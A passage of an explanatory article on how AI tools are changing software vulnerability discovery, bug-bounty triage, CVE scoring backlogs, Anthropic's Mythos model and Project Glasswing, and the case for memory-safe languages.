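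Some companies now use AI to sort the reports that AI helped to write. HackerOne released new AI tools in February 2026. At the software company Elastic, agents triage incoming HackerOne reports for $2 each and do it "85% as well as a human", according to Kakavas in *Agents vs. agents*. Whether 85% is good enough depends on which mistakes the agents make. Letting through some junk wastes a person's afternoon, but discarding a report of a serious flaw leaves the flaw open while the company believes someone has dealt with it. Stenberg's slides list the dismissal of valid reports by AI analysers as one of the technology's harms.

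Curl's decision to end its rewards also takes them away from people who do careful work, and Help Net Security expects some experienced researchers to retreat to private research and invitation-only bounties. Invitation-only programs get fewer junk reports, but they shut out unknown newcomers with real finds, whom open bounties were meant to attract.

### From an accepted report to a repaired program

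When XBOW searched open-source web applications, the bottleneck was instead reporting the flaws it found. By August 2025 it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had received CVE numbers, and had about 650 more to report. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports. For example, XBOW found a flaw in the mapping software MapProxy that exposed files on real servers, and the maintainers had not answered after 90 days.

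Lemos had been writing about this end of the process for README. His article on the NIST backlog covered the sudden halt in the agency's severity rankings, which left government agencies and some companies without an approved source for deciding what to fix first. A company that runs hundreds of programs cannot install every patch immediately. Without rankings, its staff must decide for themselves whether a new CVE is an emergency or something like the low-severity OpenSSL flaw. More discoveries add to that work, even if they are all correct.

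The rankings were never a complete guide, and Lemos's article on version 4.0 of the standard scoring system covered the system's advice that companies go beyond the basic score and judge the threat a flaw poses to them. For example, a flaw in a picture viewer matters more on a server that opens strangers' pictures all day than on a computer with no internet connection.

According to the summary of his article on vulnerable open-source components, the open-source world was making progress on producing widely used components securely, but developers needed better tools and a security culture to benefit. Suppose the picture viewer's caption code comes from a free library. The library's maintainers add the missing length check, and a count of fixed vulnerabilities goes up by one. Every program that still contains the old copy remains open to attack, and attackers can learn from the published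 fix where to look. Google's and DARPA's counts of patched vulnerabilities don't show whether those programs have been updated.

### The surge of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is particularly good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It had found thousands of bugs, and in one experiment exploited a 27-year-old flaw, since patched, in the operating system OpenBSD. In response, the Cloud Security Alliance warned of an "AI vulnerability storm" and advised companies' security chiefs to start preparing, as Dark Reading reported in *CSA: CISOs Should Prepare for Post-Mythos Exploit Storm* (2026). The story is close to Lemos's usual subject, but a reposted copy carries no byline, so it can't safely be attributed to him.

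Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to let defenders use the model first. *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About* (Jericho, 2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation among the partners. SecurityWeek reports that about 50 partners have since found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, an average of some 200 each. XBOW's total for its quarter was much smaller, at 1,060. Both figures count discoveries, and each discovery needs a fix that someone has to write, test and install.

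The defenders' head start was short. Anthropic released its Fable model to the public in June, and US export controls suspended access only briefly. Attackers had already sped up. In March, according to SecurityWeek, researchers at the security company Sysdig saw attackers exploit a newly published CVE within 20 hours, before anyone had released a working example of the attack. A volunteer maintainer can hardly be expected to respond that quickly, and neither can a company that tests patches before installing them.

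HackerOne's *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery* raises the harder problem that fixing one vulnerability makes no noticeable difference if a program has 6,000, whereas it removes about a sixth of the danger if there are only six. HackerOne suggests that people used to assume flaws were scarce because their tools found them slowly. Its first counterexample is the Firefox browser, which experts had already examined closely before Anthropic and Mozilla searched it with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

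The argument wrongly treats all flaws as equally likely to cause harm. An attacker with a similar model will tend to find the same flaws as the defender's, so those are worth fixing first even if thousands of others remain. HackerOne's point is stronger as a reason to prevent whole classes of flaw. The US government and large technology companies have urged developers to move from C and C++ to languages such as Rust that prevent most memory errors. Lemos covered this campaign in a README article headlined "Memory safety is the first step, not the last, towards secure software". The headline is right, because Rust would normally stop the overlong caption from overwriting other memory but would do nothing by itself about cross-site scripting, which accounted for half the flaws XBOW reported in open-source web applications.
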